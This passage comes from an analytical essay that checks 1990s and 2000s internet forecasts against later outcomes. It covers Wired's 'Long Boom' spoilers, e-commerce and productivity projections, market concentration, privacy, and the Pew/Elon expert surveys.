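### The ten spoilers

Beside the article, *Wired* printed a list of ten "scenario spoilers", events that could cut the boom short. People share the list on social media every year or so as an uncanny prophecy, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) confirmed that it is genuine. The blogger Jason Kottke, in *Revisiting the Long Boom*, counted seven of the ten as having happened (numbers 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). Fewer count if the events must also match the magnitudes given in the list.

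| | Spoiler | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new Cold War between the US and China, close to a hot one | Largely happened, with tariffs from 2018 and limits on chip exports from 2022 |
| 2 | New technologies fail to raise productivity and growth | Mixed, with gains that came and then faded |
| 3 | Russia becomes a kleptocracy, or turns to a nationalism that threatens Europe | Happened, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 |
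| 4 | European integration grinds to a halt | Mostly did not happen, since eight formerly communist countries joined the EU in 2004, though Britain left in 2020 |
| 5 | An ecological crisis changes the climate and disrupts the food supply everywhere | Partly, since the climate warmed and food prices jumped several times, for several reasons |
| 6 | Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Partly, with the attacks of September 11, 2001, but crime in the US fell |
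| 7 | Pollution causes a dramatic rise in cancer that overwhelms health systems | Did not happen |
| 8 | Energy prices soar and alternative energy fails to appear | Partly, since oil prices hit a record in 2008 but solar and wind power became cheap |
| 9 | An uncontrollable plague kills 200 million people or more | A pandemic came, at a much smaller size |
| 10 | A social and cultural backlash stops progress dead | A backlash came, but the rest is too vague to score |

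Only the first and third spoilers clearly happened more or less as written. The ninth was a plague that would kill 200 million people. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, less than a tenth as many. People who find the list uncanny show hindsight bias, because they remember the word "plague" and forget the figure.

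The list of ten also omits the dot-com crash and the banking crisis of 2008. The banking crisis did more than anything on the list to end the growth that Schwartz and Leyden were describing.

None of the ten is a harm caused by the network itself. Number 2 is that the technology will disappoint, number 10 is that people will turn against progress, and number 6 mentions people who fear being "ripped off" but doesn't refer to computers. The list leaves out surveillance, online fraud, manipulation and the power of a few large companies. Near the end of the main article, Schwartz and Leyden did write that an age of "information warfare" would bring new security concerns, and they called for an international agreement on cryptography, but they gave the subject only a sentence or two out of about 11,000 words. They thought the biggest dangers to the boom were political rather than technological.

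David Karpf, who teaches a university course on the history of the digital future, noticed a similar gap across the whole magazine. He wrote in 2018 that *Wired* had "scarcely explored" the idea that the internet might make politics less rational and more dogmatic (quoted in Edson 2019).

### Leyden's defence and Karpf's criticism

Leyden looked back on the article in his 2022 essay "The Great Progression". He conceded that he and Schwartz had expected more progress on climate change and people on Mars by 2020, but he thought the broad story had held up. Internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion, the Dow Jones index had risen from 5,000 in 1995 to 30,000 in 2020, and China had lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty. All ten spoilers had appeared "in some form", he wrote, but "they still did not stop the overarching story". *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*,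 on his own site, Reinvent, calls the 1997 article "highly prescient". Schwartz also still expects prosperity to keep growing, through more wars, panics and pandemics, according to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022).

The journalist Will Dunn was harsher, calling the article a "smug neoliberal fantasy" in *The end of the Long Boom* (2022). Karpf's criticism in *The Curse of the Long Boom* is more detailed. He points out that Schwartz and Leyden mentioned the spoilers only in passing, without saying how likely they were or how to prevent them. He compares this to describing a picnic at enormous length and adding that it might rain. Karpf also thinks that Schwartz and Leyden excused themselves in advance by calling their forecast a "scenario", because a scenario of this sort is really a prediction that its makers can deny having made. And he argues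 that their optimism came first and the evidence second. This optimism encouraged readers to wait for the gains from new technology instead of asking who would receive them and how governments should tax them.

His main complaint is that people who reinterpret old predictions until they come out right learn nothing at all. He builds on a maxim by the writer Dan Davies, that people who make no predictions never know what to be surprised by.

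Leyden has a point about China, and about the number of people online. Karpf says less about either than he should, since the fall in extreme poverty was among the largest benefits anyone forecast in 1997. But Leyden and Schwartz's list was supposed to name events that could cut the boom short. If all ten happened and the boom carried on regardless, they were wrong about what those events would do, and Leyden is counting the error as a success. If the "overarching story" includes the growth rate, the boom did not carry on. The story holds up only if it means that technology would spread and many people would become richer, which would have been true in almost any outcome short of a world war.

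"The Great Progression" makes a similar promise for 2025 to 2050, with ten new spoilers, and Leyden is turning the idea into a book. In it, he wrote in 2022 that American politics had tipped towards progressivism and that the era of Reagan and Trump had ended in 2020, but Trump won the presidency again in 2024.

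## Forecasts of online commerce and productivity, 1997 to 2001

When *Wired* published "The Long Boom", government officials, market researchers and academic economists were also forecasting the internet economy. Most of their forecasts can be checked against the Census Bureau's later counts of online sales. Nearly all the forecasters correctly predicted that people and companies would move a growing share of their business online. They were less reliable about how large this shift would be and when it would happen, and least reliable about who would keep the gains.

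### Trade between companies

In 1998, Margherio and colleagues wrote that companies might do more than $300 billion of business with each other over the internet in 2002. They took the figure from business executives and Forrester, and said they were not trying to predict the size of the market themselves.

Forrester predicted in mid-1997 that online trade would reach $327 billion by 2002, and eighteen months later it predicted $1.3 trillion by 2003 (Ploskina, 1998, *Forrester: E-commerce in the Trillions by 2003*). It put the total for 1998 at $43 billion, so trade would have to roughly double every year for five years. Forrester expected this growth because it thought companies that moved their purchasing online would press their suppliers and customers to follow.

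Forrester raised the forecast again in *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*. Forrester expected 53 percent of the trade to pass through "eMarketplaces", meaning auctions and exchanges where many companies could buy and sell. Its competitors were no more cautious. E-Commerce Times' *Forecasters Fuel Feeding Frenzy on B2B Projections* lists a Boston Consulting Group forecast of $2.8 trillion in the United States by 2003 and a GartnerGroup forecast of $7.29 trillion worldwide by 2004.

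Whether Forrester's forecast of $327 billion was too low or too high depends on whether older private networks count as part of the internet. The Census Bureau estimated that American businesses sold each other $1,072 billion of goods over computer networks in 2002, more than three times the forecast. But that total included sales over the private networks that large companies had used since the 1970s to exchange standardized electronic orders and invoices. Wholesalers made 86 percent of their electronic sales over these networks. The Bureau gave no such split for manufacturers, who accounted for most of the total. If manufacturers used the private networks as heavily as wholesalers did, only about $150 billion of the trade (14 percent) was new internet business, less than half of what Forrester forecast.

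Forrester's $1.3 trillion forecast for 2003 was for trade on the internet, but it looks close to the official total only if sales over private networks are counted. Its $2.7 trillion forecast for 2004 was almost certainly too high on any definition. The Census Bureau put wholesalers' electronic sales that year at $825 billion, a figure that includes manufacturers' own sales offices, which the bureau had added to its wholesale survey in 2003. For the forecast to be right, manufacturers would have needed nearly $1.9 trillion of electronic sales, about half the value of their total shipments in 2002. Their electronic sales in 2002 were $752 billion, up less than 4 percent from the year before. Most of the independent eMarketplaces closed within a few years.

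### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

In their introduction, Margherio and colleagues also stated as fact that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". This was the report's most influential error. The figure came from UUNET, a company that carried a large part of the traffic, by way of a white paper by Inktomi, which sold software for handling heavy traffic. In a later chapter, Margherio and colleagues called it UUNET's estimate.

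Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by about 12.5 in a year (2^3.65). Margherio and colleagues reported figures that cast doubt on this. The number of users had risen from fewer than 40 million in 1996 to more than 100 million at the end of 1997, or about two and a half times. Traffic could have grown 12.5 times only if the average user had also begun sending and receiving about five times as much data. Yet the most common household modem still took 46 minutes to download a three-and-a-half-minute video.

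In 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked UUNET's claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. They found that traffic was doubling roughly every year and had grown about as fast as UUNET said only for a short time, in 1995 and 1996. Over five years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 32, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by more than 300,000. Telecommunications companies that believed the higher rate laid far more optical fibre than was needed, and much of it went unused for years.

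### Online shopping

Forecasts of online shopping went from far too low to far too high in about two years. In 1998, Margherio and colleagues reported a conservative forecast of $7 billion in sales by 2000. The Commerce Department's sequel, *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (Henry, Cooke and colleagues, 1999), reported that sales had probably passed that level in 1998. Forecasters now expected $40 billion to $80 billion by 2002.

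Forrester's forecasts of online sales rose as well. In 1998 it forecast $108 billion by 2003 (*Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*), in 1999 $184 billion by 2004 (*Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004*), and in 2000 $269 billion for 2005 (*The web and web enabled devices will generate 269 billion in sales*).

The outcomes below come from the Census Bureau, whose figures exclude travel, and from Forrester itself. Forrester counted $141.4 billion of online sales in 2004 including travel, and $89.0 billion without it. It also reported that sales rose 23.8 percent that year, which puts the 2003 total at about $114 billion including travel.

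| Forecast of US online retail sales | Figure and date | Outcome | Forecast as share of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Margherio and colleagues, 1998 | $7 billion by 2000 | $29 billion | 24% |
| Forrester, 1998 | $108 billion by 2003, with travel | about $114 billion | 95% |
| Reported by Henry and colleagues, 1999 | $40 to $80 billion by 2002 | $44 billion | 91% to 182% |
| Forrester, 1999 | $184 billion by 2004 | $141 billion with travel, $89 billion without | 130% or 207% |
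| Forrester, 2000 | $269 billion by 2005 | about $172 billion with travel (Forrester's estimate during 2005) | 156% |

Forrester's 1998 forecast was nearly exact, but each later revision made it less accurate. The firm revised the forecast because sales had beaten its expectations, and assumed they would continue to.

Margherio and colleagues also reported a forecast based on a comparable past case, the mail-order business. If online shopping grew to the same size, they wrote, it could reach $115 billion in five to eight years, or between 2003 and 2006. Census figures put online retail sales at $55 billion in 2003 and roughly $110 billion in 2006. The estimate was about right for 2006 and about double the actual figure for 2003, and few forecasters of the time did better.

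The dot-com crash had little visible effect on online retail sales. Investors had badly overestimated what most of the new internet companies were worth, and the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, lost almost four-fifths of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Online retail sales still rose from $29 billion in 2000 to $44 billion in 2002. In 2002 alone they grew by 29 percent, while all retail sales grew by 2 percent.

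Economists at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, forecast online shopping more cautiously than the market researchers did. Rivlin and Litan (2001), in *The Economy and the Internet*, summarized a project in which academics forecast the internet's effects on eight parts of the economy. Joseph Bailey of the University of Maryland covered retailing. Online sales were then about 1 percent of all retail sales, and he thought they were unlikely to pass 10 percent in the foreseeable future.

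Online sales passed 10 percent of US retail sales in about 2019. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) puts them at 17.1 percent for the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter they were $347.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026), or nearly 18 percent of retail sales, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Bailey's forecast held for about eighteen years, which was long enough for most shopkeepers but not for anyone who built a shopping mall expecting to own it for forty years.

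Bailey also expected "hybrid" retailers, with both shops and websites, to become the dominant type. He noticed that online sellers were acquiring warehouses and that shop chains were opening websites, and both trends continued. But Amazon, which started with no shops, became the biggest online seller.

### The productivity forecast

The largest benefit economists forecast was faster growth in productivity, or output per hour worked, which largely determines wages and living standards. Rivlin and Litan wrote that US productivity grew about 2.5 percent a year for nearly three decades after the Second World War, 1.4 percent from 1973 to 1995, and about 3 percent after that. Economists had not predicted the slowdown or the recovery. The question in 2001 was whether the internet would sustain the faster rate.

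For the Brookings project, Rivlin and Litan asked each expert to examine the firms that used the internet most intensively and estimate how much it had saved them. The experts then estimated how much the rest of each sector would save over the next five years by copying those firms.

Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School started his manufacturing estimate with Cisco, a networking equipment maker that put its own savings at more than 5 percent of costs. He assumed other manufacturers would save much less, 1 to 2 percent over five years, which would add 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year to manufacturing productivity. In health care, Patricia Danzon and Michael Furukawa of the University of Pennsylvania reported that a paper insurance claim cost $10 to $15 to process, while web-based firms might process one for 2 to 4 cents. They put the possible saving at $20 billion a year.

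Brookings' *Beyond the Dot.coms* (2001) forecast that the internet would add roughly 0.25 to 0.50 percent a year to productivity growth across the whole economy for five years. Rivlin and Litan also wrote that savings could "easily exceed" $200 billion a year. The two figures are consistent, since five years of the extra growth would raise output by 1.3 to 2.5 percent, or $130 billion to $250 billion in an economy of about $10 trillion.

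The method had an obvious weakness, because leading firms may be unusual and may exaggerate their own success. In 2001, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it could not sell, despite the online links to suppliers that had made it a model of efficient management. The forecasters knew their estimates were uncertain. In *The "New Economy"*, a commentary for a 2001 Federal Reserve conference, Rivlin called the results speculative and wrote that economists had "abysmal track records" at predicting how technology would affect productivity.

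For a few years the forecast looked too low. Productivity grew a little under 3 percent a year over the next five years, well above the roughly 2 percent that government forecasters expected by 2010. But most of that growth came before the end of 2004, and from 2005 to 2019 the rate was about 1.5 percent, close to its rate before the internet.

None of this shows whether the forecast was right because, as Rivlin and Litan pointed out, nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without the internet. The nearest evidence concerns information technology as a whole. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2013 that it had added about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1995 to 2004, but only about 0.6 points from 2004 to 2012. The initial boost was larger than Brookings had forecast for the internet alone, but it faded much sooner than the enthusiasts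 of the late 1990s had expected.

In health care, the predicted change in process happened, but the result was disappointing. Nearly all American insurance claims are now electronic, as Danzon and Furukawa hoped, but the United States still spends more on health administration than any other rich country. Much of the cost comes from having many insurers with different rules, and sending claims faster does little to change that.

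### Robert Gordon's dissent

Robert Gordon, a leading productivity economist at Northwestern University, thought the enthusiasm was misplaced. According to Rivlin and Litan, he argued that the benefits of computers had gone mostly to the industries that made them, and ranked the internet only thirteenth among the major innovations of the past century. In a 2000 article he compared it with electric light, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. He argued that those inventions had changed how people lived, while much of what people did on the web replaced something they already did another way. He also argued that many companies were building websites only to keep competitors from taking their customers, which shifted sales between companies without raising output.

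Henry and colleagues' otherwise very optimistic report had included figures that supported Gordon. From 1990 to 1997, output per worker grew 10.4 percent a year in industries that produced information technology and 0.5 percent a year in all other industries.

Rivlin and Litan replied that the improvement probably came from lasting changes in the economy, because productivity growth had sped up late in a long expansion, when it usually slows as companies hire less productive workers. They also mentioned research by their Brookings colleagues Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth, which *The Economist* had used to show that industries investing heavily in computers were not becoming more productive.

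Later evidence partly supports each side. Triplett and Bosworth themselves went on to find that productivity growth had sped up after 1995 in many service industries, including some that used computers heavily without making them. Gordon was therefore wrong that the gains had hardly spread. He was also wrong about the next few years, when productivity grew faster than before, but he was right that the boom would not last. His view was a better guide to the twenty years after 2001 than Forrester's forecasts or "The Long Boom", but not to the first three.

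### What later studies found

Economists have since tried to separate the internet's effect from that of other changes in the same period, usually by comparing places that got fast connections at different times.

The largest estimate of broadband's effect on growth comes from Nina Czernich and colleagues, who studied 25 rich countries from 1996 to 2007. They found that ten more broadband subscriptions per hundred people raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. That is hard to believe as a general rule. The United States had about 25 subscriptions per hundred people by the end of the 2000s, which implies a rise in growth of two to four points, but its growth fell. The estimate probably includes some growth that had other causes.

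Margherio and colleagues forecast that the new economy would destroy millions of jobs and create even more, most of them better paid. They expected newspaper printers and delivery drivers to lose work as news moved online, while other workers shifted to writing content and managing computers. Employment at American newspaper publishers did fall, from about 412,000 in 2001 to 174,000 in 2016. But many reporters and editors also lost their jobs, because the advertising that paid their salaries had moved to other websites.

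Anders Akerman and colleagues reported in 2015 that broadband made skilled workers in Norwegian firms more productive and better paid but replaced some less skilled workers in routine tasks. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen reported more even gains in Africa in 2019. When undersea cables brought fast internet there, employment rose in connected areas, including among less educated people.

Gains also varied by place. Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein found in 2012 that business investment in the internet was associated with faster wage growth in only about 6 percent of American counties, which were already richer, more educated and more populous than the rest. Margherio and colleagues had expected the internet to let even the smallest home office take part in electronic commerce. Small offices could do so, but wage gains were still uneven across counties.

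The telecommuting forecast came true late. Margherio and colleagues quoted a government estimate that up to 15 million Americans might be telecommuting within a decade. Census surveys found about 6 million people working mainly from home in 2008 and 27.6 million in 2021. The 2021 figure was due in large part to the pandemic, since the network had already been fast enough for years.

Rivlin correctly predicted that many benefits would not show up in GDP, the standard measure of national output. These may be the internet's largest benefits. In online choice experiments published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers measured how much money people would accept to give up a service for a year. The median was about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email and $3,600 for online maps, and nearly all users pay nothing for these services.

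These numbers are probably more useful for ranking services than for adding up their value, because people's answers assume that everyone else still has the service. People can also overvalue a habit. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Many had asked for $100 or more to do it, but those who left reported feeling slightly happier.

Some economists have argued that measured productivity slowed after 2004 because GDP leaves out much of the value of free digital services. Chad Syverson tested this in 2017. He calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher without the slowdown. He found that estimates of the uncounted value of digital services, though large, fell far short of that, so they could not explain the slowdown.

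### Who kept the gains

Rivlin and Litan were most confident in their forecast of who would benefit, writing that there should be "no mistake" that the winners would be consumers and not businesses. They expected buyers to compare prices over a wide area, which would force sellers to match the lowest price and shrink profit margins. They called the internet a "great equalizer" that would let a company anywhere in the world win customers with a better product.

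Much of this happened. Rivlin and Litan used the low charges of online stockbrokers as an example, and the big online brokers cut their standard commissions to zero in 2019. Shoppers can now compare prices in seconds, and small manufacturers sell to customers in other countries.

But a few companies became far larger than any of these forecasters expected. Amazon makes roughly two-fifths of American online retail sales by common industry estimates, and Google handles about nine in ten web searches. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Profit margins in the wider economy did not shrink either. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that listed American companies' average markup over marginal cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of that increase, which began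 long before the web, so the internet can't be the whole cause.

Rivlin and Litan allowed for this outcome in a parenthesis, writing that competition would push prices down "unless firms accumulate and then abuse their monopoly positions". They named this harm but did not account for it in their forecast.

Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers, who had just finished serving as US Treasury secretary, went further at the conference where Rivlin spoke. The two economists argued that information businesses have high starting costs, almost no cost for each extra customer, and network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful as more people join. A business like that can undercut any smaller competitor, so they expected a few large firms to dominate a growing share of the economy.

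Rivlin disagreed, saying that most of the economy would always produce things like food, cars and haircuts, and that the internet might make those industries more competitive. She also expected networks to "break down as they get too big to manage effectively", but Facebook now has about three billion users.

DeLong and Summers predicted concentration and explained the mechanism, while the Brookings forecast, which policymakers were more likely to use, mentioned it in a parenthesis. The forecasters disagreed partly about which businesses belonged to the information industry. Rivlin treated retailing as an industry that would use the internet, and would not have expected a retailer to behave like a software company. Amazon did, because its marketplace attracts sellers who want to reach its customers, and those sellers attract more customers.

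### One sentence on harms

Margherio and colleagues listed the harms in a single sentence in the last chapter of their 1998 report. They wrote that the digital economy might bring invasions of privacy, easier access for children to pornography, violence and hate speech, more sophisticated crime, and "a host of other as-yet unknown problems". All the harms they named occurred. They gave no likelihood, size or date for any of them, though they gave a size and a date for their trade forecast.

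Just before that sentence, Margherio and colleagues recalled that the Industrial Revolution had brought pollution, child labour and unsafe workplaces, and that societies had often been slow to respond. Oddly, they still advised governments not to burden electronic commerce with "extensive regulation, taxation or censorship" and to leave rules to private groups where possible. They said government and business should deal with the problems without holding back commercial growth.

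This was already official policy. Henry and colleagues list the five principles that the White House set out in 1997. The first two were that the private sector should lead and that government should avoid undue restrictions. A 1996 law had also shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted.

Margherio and colleagues discussed privacy at more length in their chapter on shopping, but mainly as an obstacle to sales. They cited a poll in which more than three-quarters of internet users said they would use the web more if their privacy were guaranteed. They wrote that companies often collected information without letting people refuse, and that some people learned a firm had sold their details only when unwanted email arrived. They recommended self-regulation, with real rules and some recourse for customers when companies broke them.

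Margherio and colleagues also forecast that targeted marketing would "likely become commonplace" if users became convinced that they could protect their privacy. It became commonplace even though most users were not convinced. In a 2019 Pew survey, about eight in ten Americans said they had little or no control over the data companies collected about them. The forecasters had assumed that worried customers would stay away and that companies would have to reassure them. Lockhart had made much the same assumption about cable companies in 1983.

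Congress acted on part of the list in 1998, when it passed a law requiring websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. For adults, the government waited for self-regulation to work. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, surveyed commercial websites and found that only 20 percent at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy practices. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a law covering everyone, but Congress had still not passed one 25 years later.

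## Expert surveys about life in 2020

Forecasters in the 1990s chose their own subjects, so someone who wrote about online shopping never had to give an opinion on surveillance. In 2004 the Pew Research Center's internet project and Elon University began putting the same statements about the future, some hopeful and some gloomy, to hundreds of experts. The first questionnaire was about 2014. Four more, between 2005 and 2011, were about 2020, and in December 2020 the organisers checked how some of the answers had turned out.

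### The respondents and the questions

The organisers first emailed people who had made predictions in the early 1990s, many of them from Elon's database, and asked them to forward the invitation to colleagues (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005, *The Future of the Internet*). The 1,286 people who replied included Vint Cerf, Esther Dyson and the security writer Simson Garfinkel. About half of the respondents had been online before 1993. Later rounds also drew on technology organisations and Pew's mailing list. In this kind of survey, called a canvassing, the organisers invite experts, the experts decide whether to take part, and the results do not represent any wider population.

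In 2004 respondents could agree with a statement, disagree with it or "challenge" it, for instance because they disliked the wording. The organisers dropped the third option in the next two rounds. From 2009 they wrote pairs of opposite scenarios for 2020 and asked respondents to pick the more likely one. According to CMSWire, they warned participants that some choices "may be impossible to decide" and hoped the difficulty of choosing would prompt written comments.

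### Why a share is not a probability

When 66 percent of experts agree that something will happen, that figure shows how many think it more likely than not, but not how likely they think it is. If ten experts each give an event a 60 percent chance, all ten will agree that it will happen. If three are 95 percent sure and the other seven put the chance at 40 percent, only three will agree, although the average estimate is 56.5 percent.

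Many statements also contained several predictions. One respondent in 2004 asked how to answer if A and B seemed likely but C did not. Anderson and Rainie (2006), in *The Future of the Internet II*, explain that they layered the scenarios to provoke discussion, and that many people who ticked "agree" accepted only part of a scenario. The written comments are therefore often more useful than the percentages. Some reporters were sceptical of the whole exercise, and Network Computing's *The Internet In 2020* (2008) questioned what could count as expertise in events that had not happened.

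### The 2004 predictions for 2014

The first questionnaire had 14 statements, with roughly equal numbers of good, bad and neutral outcomes. The table gives seven of the statements. The shares do not add up to 100 percent because 15 to 20 percent of people skipped each question.

| Statement about 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed or challenged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one devastating attack on the network or the country's power grid | 66% | 18% | False alarm, unless costly viruses count |
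| More surveillance through networked devices, and more arrests because of it | 59% | 23% | Surveillance grew, but nobody can count the arrests |
| 90 percent of Americans have much faster connections at home | 52% | 28% | About 70 percent of adults had broadband at home |
| Groups of political and religious zealots grow | 48% | 33% | Groups such as Islamic State recruited online |
| Larger social networks, and more trust in society as a result | 39% | 47% | Networks grew, but trust did not |
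| Most people filter out opposing views, which deepens political division | 32% | 50% | Division grew, but researchers dispute the internet's part in it |
| Secure online voting, with more than half of American votes cast online | 32% | 50% | Did not happen |

Experts expected harms from the internet as well as benefits. Nine years before Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting, a majority of these respondents expected surveillance to grow (second row). Elon University compared the 2004 statements with its database and found that predictions from 1990 to 1995 had also leaned towards more surveillance, attacks on the network and stronger extremist groups.

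The experts came closest to a consensus on the prediction of a devastating attack, which was the clearest false alarm of the seven. But the word "devastating" was open to interpretation. Garfinkel wrote that such attacks already happened every 6 to 12 months, and asked whether the organisers meant one that killed people. Fred Hapgood, a science writer, thought the network was too decentralised to go down for 24 hours. The first confirmed cyberattack to cut off electricity happened in Ukraine in December 2015, and power was restored within hours.

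In 2014 the organisers improved the question by specifying an attack by 2025 that would cause tens of billions of dollars in damage and widespread harm to a nation's security. About 61 percent of respondents expected one and 39 percent did not, according to the trade news site Next TV. The nearest candidate is probably NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017. The US government estimated its damage at about $10 billion, which is well short of the harm in the question.

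The statement about trust failed for a different reason, which was that it linked trust to the growth of people's social networks. Many respondents accepted that networks would grow, but some called the link to trust "a horrible generalization", and one expected spam, fraud and rumours to reduce trust. The 39 percent who agreed with the statement and the 47 percent who didn't may have had similar views about the growth of networks, which did happen.

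The questionnaire also asked the experts where the internet had fallen short over the previous ten years. Many named spam and viruses, which had spread unchecked, and the gap between people with and without access. Others were disappointed that schools, health care and civic life had changed so slowly. "We forgot to build the Internet with enough security and economics," one wrote. Charles Firestone of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, had expected online commerce to do more damage to local shops and local taxes than it had. Some harms had already exceeded the experts' expectations in 2004, about twelve years before public regret became common.

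### The eight forecasts for 2020

Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight forecasts in *Predicting the Internet*. The dates below come from the original surveys because the 2020 review's summary has the wrong year for two of them.

| Forecast for 2020 | Experts' answer | Result by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence (2009–10) | 81% agreed | No clear score |
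| Institutions are significantly more efficient and responsive (2009–10) | 72% agreed | Benefit late, and hard to measure |
| Virtual reality makes people more productive, but many become addicted (2005–06) | 56% agreed | Neither came, so the addiction was a false alarm |
| Cheap mobile internet is available to anyone, anywhere (2005–06) | 56% agreed | Benefit came at a smaller size |
| Few lines divide work from personal time, "and that's OK" (2007–08) | 56% agreed | The lines blurred, but "OK" is doubtful |
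| Technology firms must not help governments act against their users (2011) | 51% agreed | Benefit did not come |
| English displaces some other languages (2005–06) | 57% disagreed | Harm rightly doubted |
| The internet has greatly advanced social tolerance (2007–08) | 56% disagreed | Benefit rightly doubted |

The experts did better when they rejected a statement than when they accepted one. None of the six statements that a majority accepted clearly came true as written, nor did either of the two that a majority rejected. The wording explains much of this, because a statement with four or five parts rarely comes true in full. Anyone who disagreed with every statement would have had a good record.

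The mobile forecast was close. By the end of 2020, 93 percent of the world's people lived within range of a mobile signal fast enough for the internet, but only about 54 percent had used the internet in 2019. The price was also not low everywhere, with a gigabyte of mobile data costing an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe and $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Vogels and colleagues call the forecast about work "indisputably true", but that overstates its accuracy. In the scenario, office workers in rich countries had "willingly" given up the boundary between work and leisure, and were better off for it. In 2020, many office workers were working at home because a pandemic had closed their offices.

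The 51 percent who were hopeful about technology firms chose a scenario in which a Western company that helped an authoritarian government monitor or block protesters would face serious penalties in other markets. Another 34 percent chose a scenario in which firms would earn significant income by censoring their services for such governments. Vogels and colleagues judge that neither came true. Governments shut down the internet 213 times in 33 countries in 2019. Some social media companies helped censor dissent, while others gave dissenters a place to speak.

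*The Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008) reports that 32 percent of respondents accepted a scenario in which greater tolerance would bring less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes by 2020. The majority rejected it and was right. But tolerance did grow in some respects. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had predicted more polarisation, pointed out in 2020 that Americans had accepted gay marriage very quickly.

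Seventy-two percent of respondents expected more responsive institutions by 2020, but Anderson and Rainie (2010) cautioned in *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* that bureaucratic resistance would probably "draw out the timeline". Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, went further than the scenario and expected people to be well on the way to governing and educating themselves by 2020. In 2020 he told the organisers that this would take another ten years.

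### How the organisers chose

The review covers nine of the 33 questions in the four surveys about 2020, and treats two of the nine, on virtual and augmented reality, as one forecast. Vogels and colleagues do not explain how they chose the questions, and Rainie and Anderson were assessing surveys they had run themselves. The results in the table therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate.

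They do not seem to have picked only the flattering forecasts, because they left out some of the best as well as some bad ones. In 2007–08, 77 percent of respondents expected the phone to be the main way most people connected, and 78 percent expected engineers to keep improving the original internet rather than replace it. Both forecasts were right or very nearly right. In 2005–06, 58 percent agreed that people who rejected technology would form a separate culture and that some would turn to terrorism or other violence. Arsonists did attack dozens of British phone masts in 2020, but many of them had picked up their theory about 5G and Covid-19 online, which is nearly the opposite of what the scenario described.

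The experts were generally better at forecasting equipment than at forecasting how people would behave once they had it. In 2006, Anderson and Rainie noticed that their respondents agreed more about the technology than about its effects.

Vogels and colleagues were more generous in choosing people to interview than in choosing forecasts. They credit Louis Nauges, a French technology strategist, with anticipating mobile connectivity well, and he called his own predictions "reasonably accurate". He was right that mobile internet would dominate, but wrong that by 2020 most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second anywhere and phones would hold no applications of their own. Ordinary connections in 2020 were many times slower than that.

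### Carr and Cascio on intelligence

The most lopsided result in the review, 81 percent to 16 percent, came from an argument between two writers. In his 2008 *Atlantic* essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", Nicholas Carr wrote that he had found it harder to read deeply and suspected that searching and browsing were to blame. Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, replied in the same magazine a year later that people online were getting better at finding meaning in confusion and solving unfamiliar problems.

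The organisers turned this into two scenarios. In one, people had become smarter and made better choices, and "Nicholas Carr was wrong". In the other, the internet had not enhanced intelligence and might be lowering the IQs of heavy users. The 81 percent figure came from a group of 371 experts who regularly took part, according to Silicon UK's *Using Google Doesn't Make You Stupid Says Research*. Among all 895 respondents, the figure was 76 percent.

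Neither scenario accurately described Carr's view. He answered that average IQ scores would not measure the internet's effect, because it was moving people from contemplative thinking towards quick, practical thinking. Someone could expect IQ scores to rise and still agree with him.

In 2020 Carr thought the evidence had vindicated him. "I wish I could say that the research has proved me wrong," he told the organisers. He relied partly on experiments by the psychologist Adrian Ward, in which people did worse on tests of memory and reasoning when their phones were nearby, even if they weren't using them. That evidence is weaker than Carr suggested, because Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda repeated one of the experiments in 2022 and did not find the effect. A 2019 research review that Vogels and colleagues cite found signs of harm to attention, but also support for Cascio's point that people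 can now go beyond what they have learned. The 81 percent were too confident, but it is too early to say that the 16 percent were right.

### What the experts had overlooked

Cascio no longer thought that intelligence had been the right subject. He told the organisers that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, as had most futurists. They had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind, and had taken "mind" to mean intelligence. Blogs and search engines made it look like a tool for finding information, but people mainly used it to interact with one another. Google might or might not be making people stupid, Cascio said, but the internet "certainly seems to be making us angry". Studies disagree on whether social media worsens people's moods.

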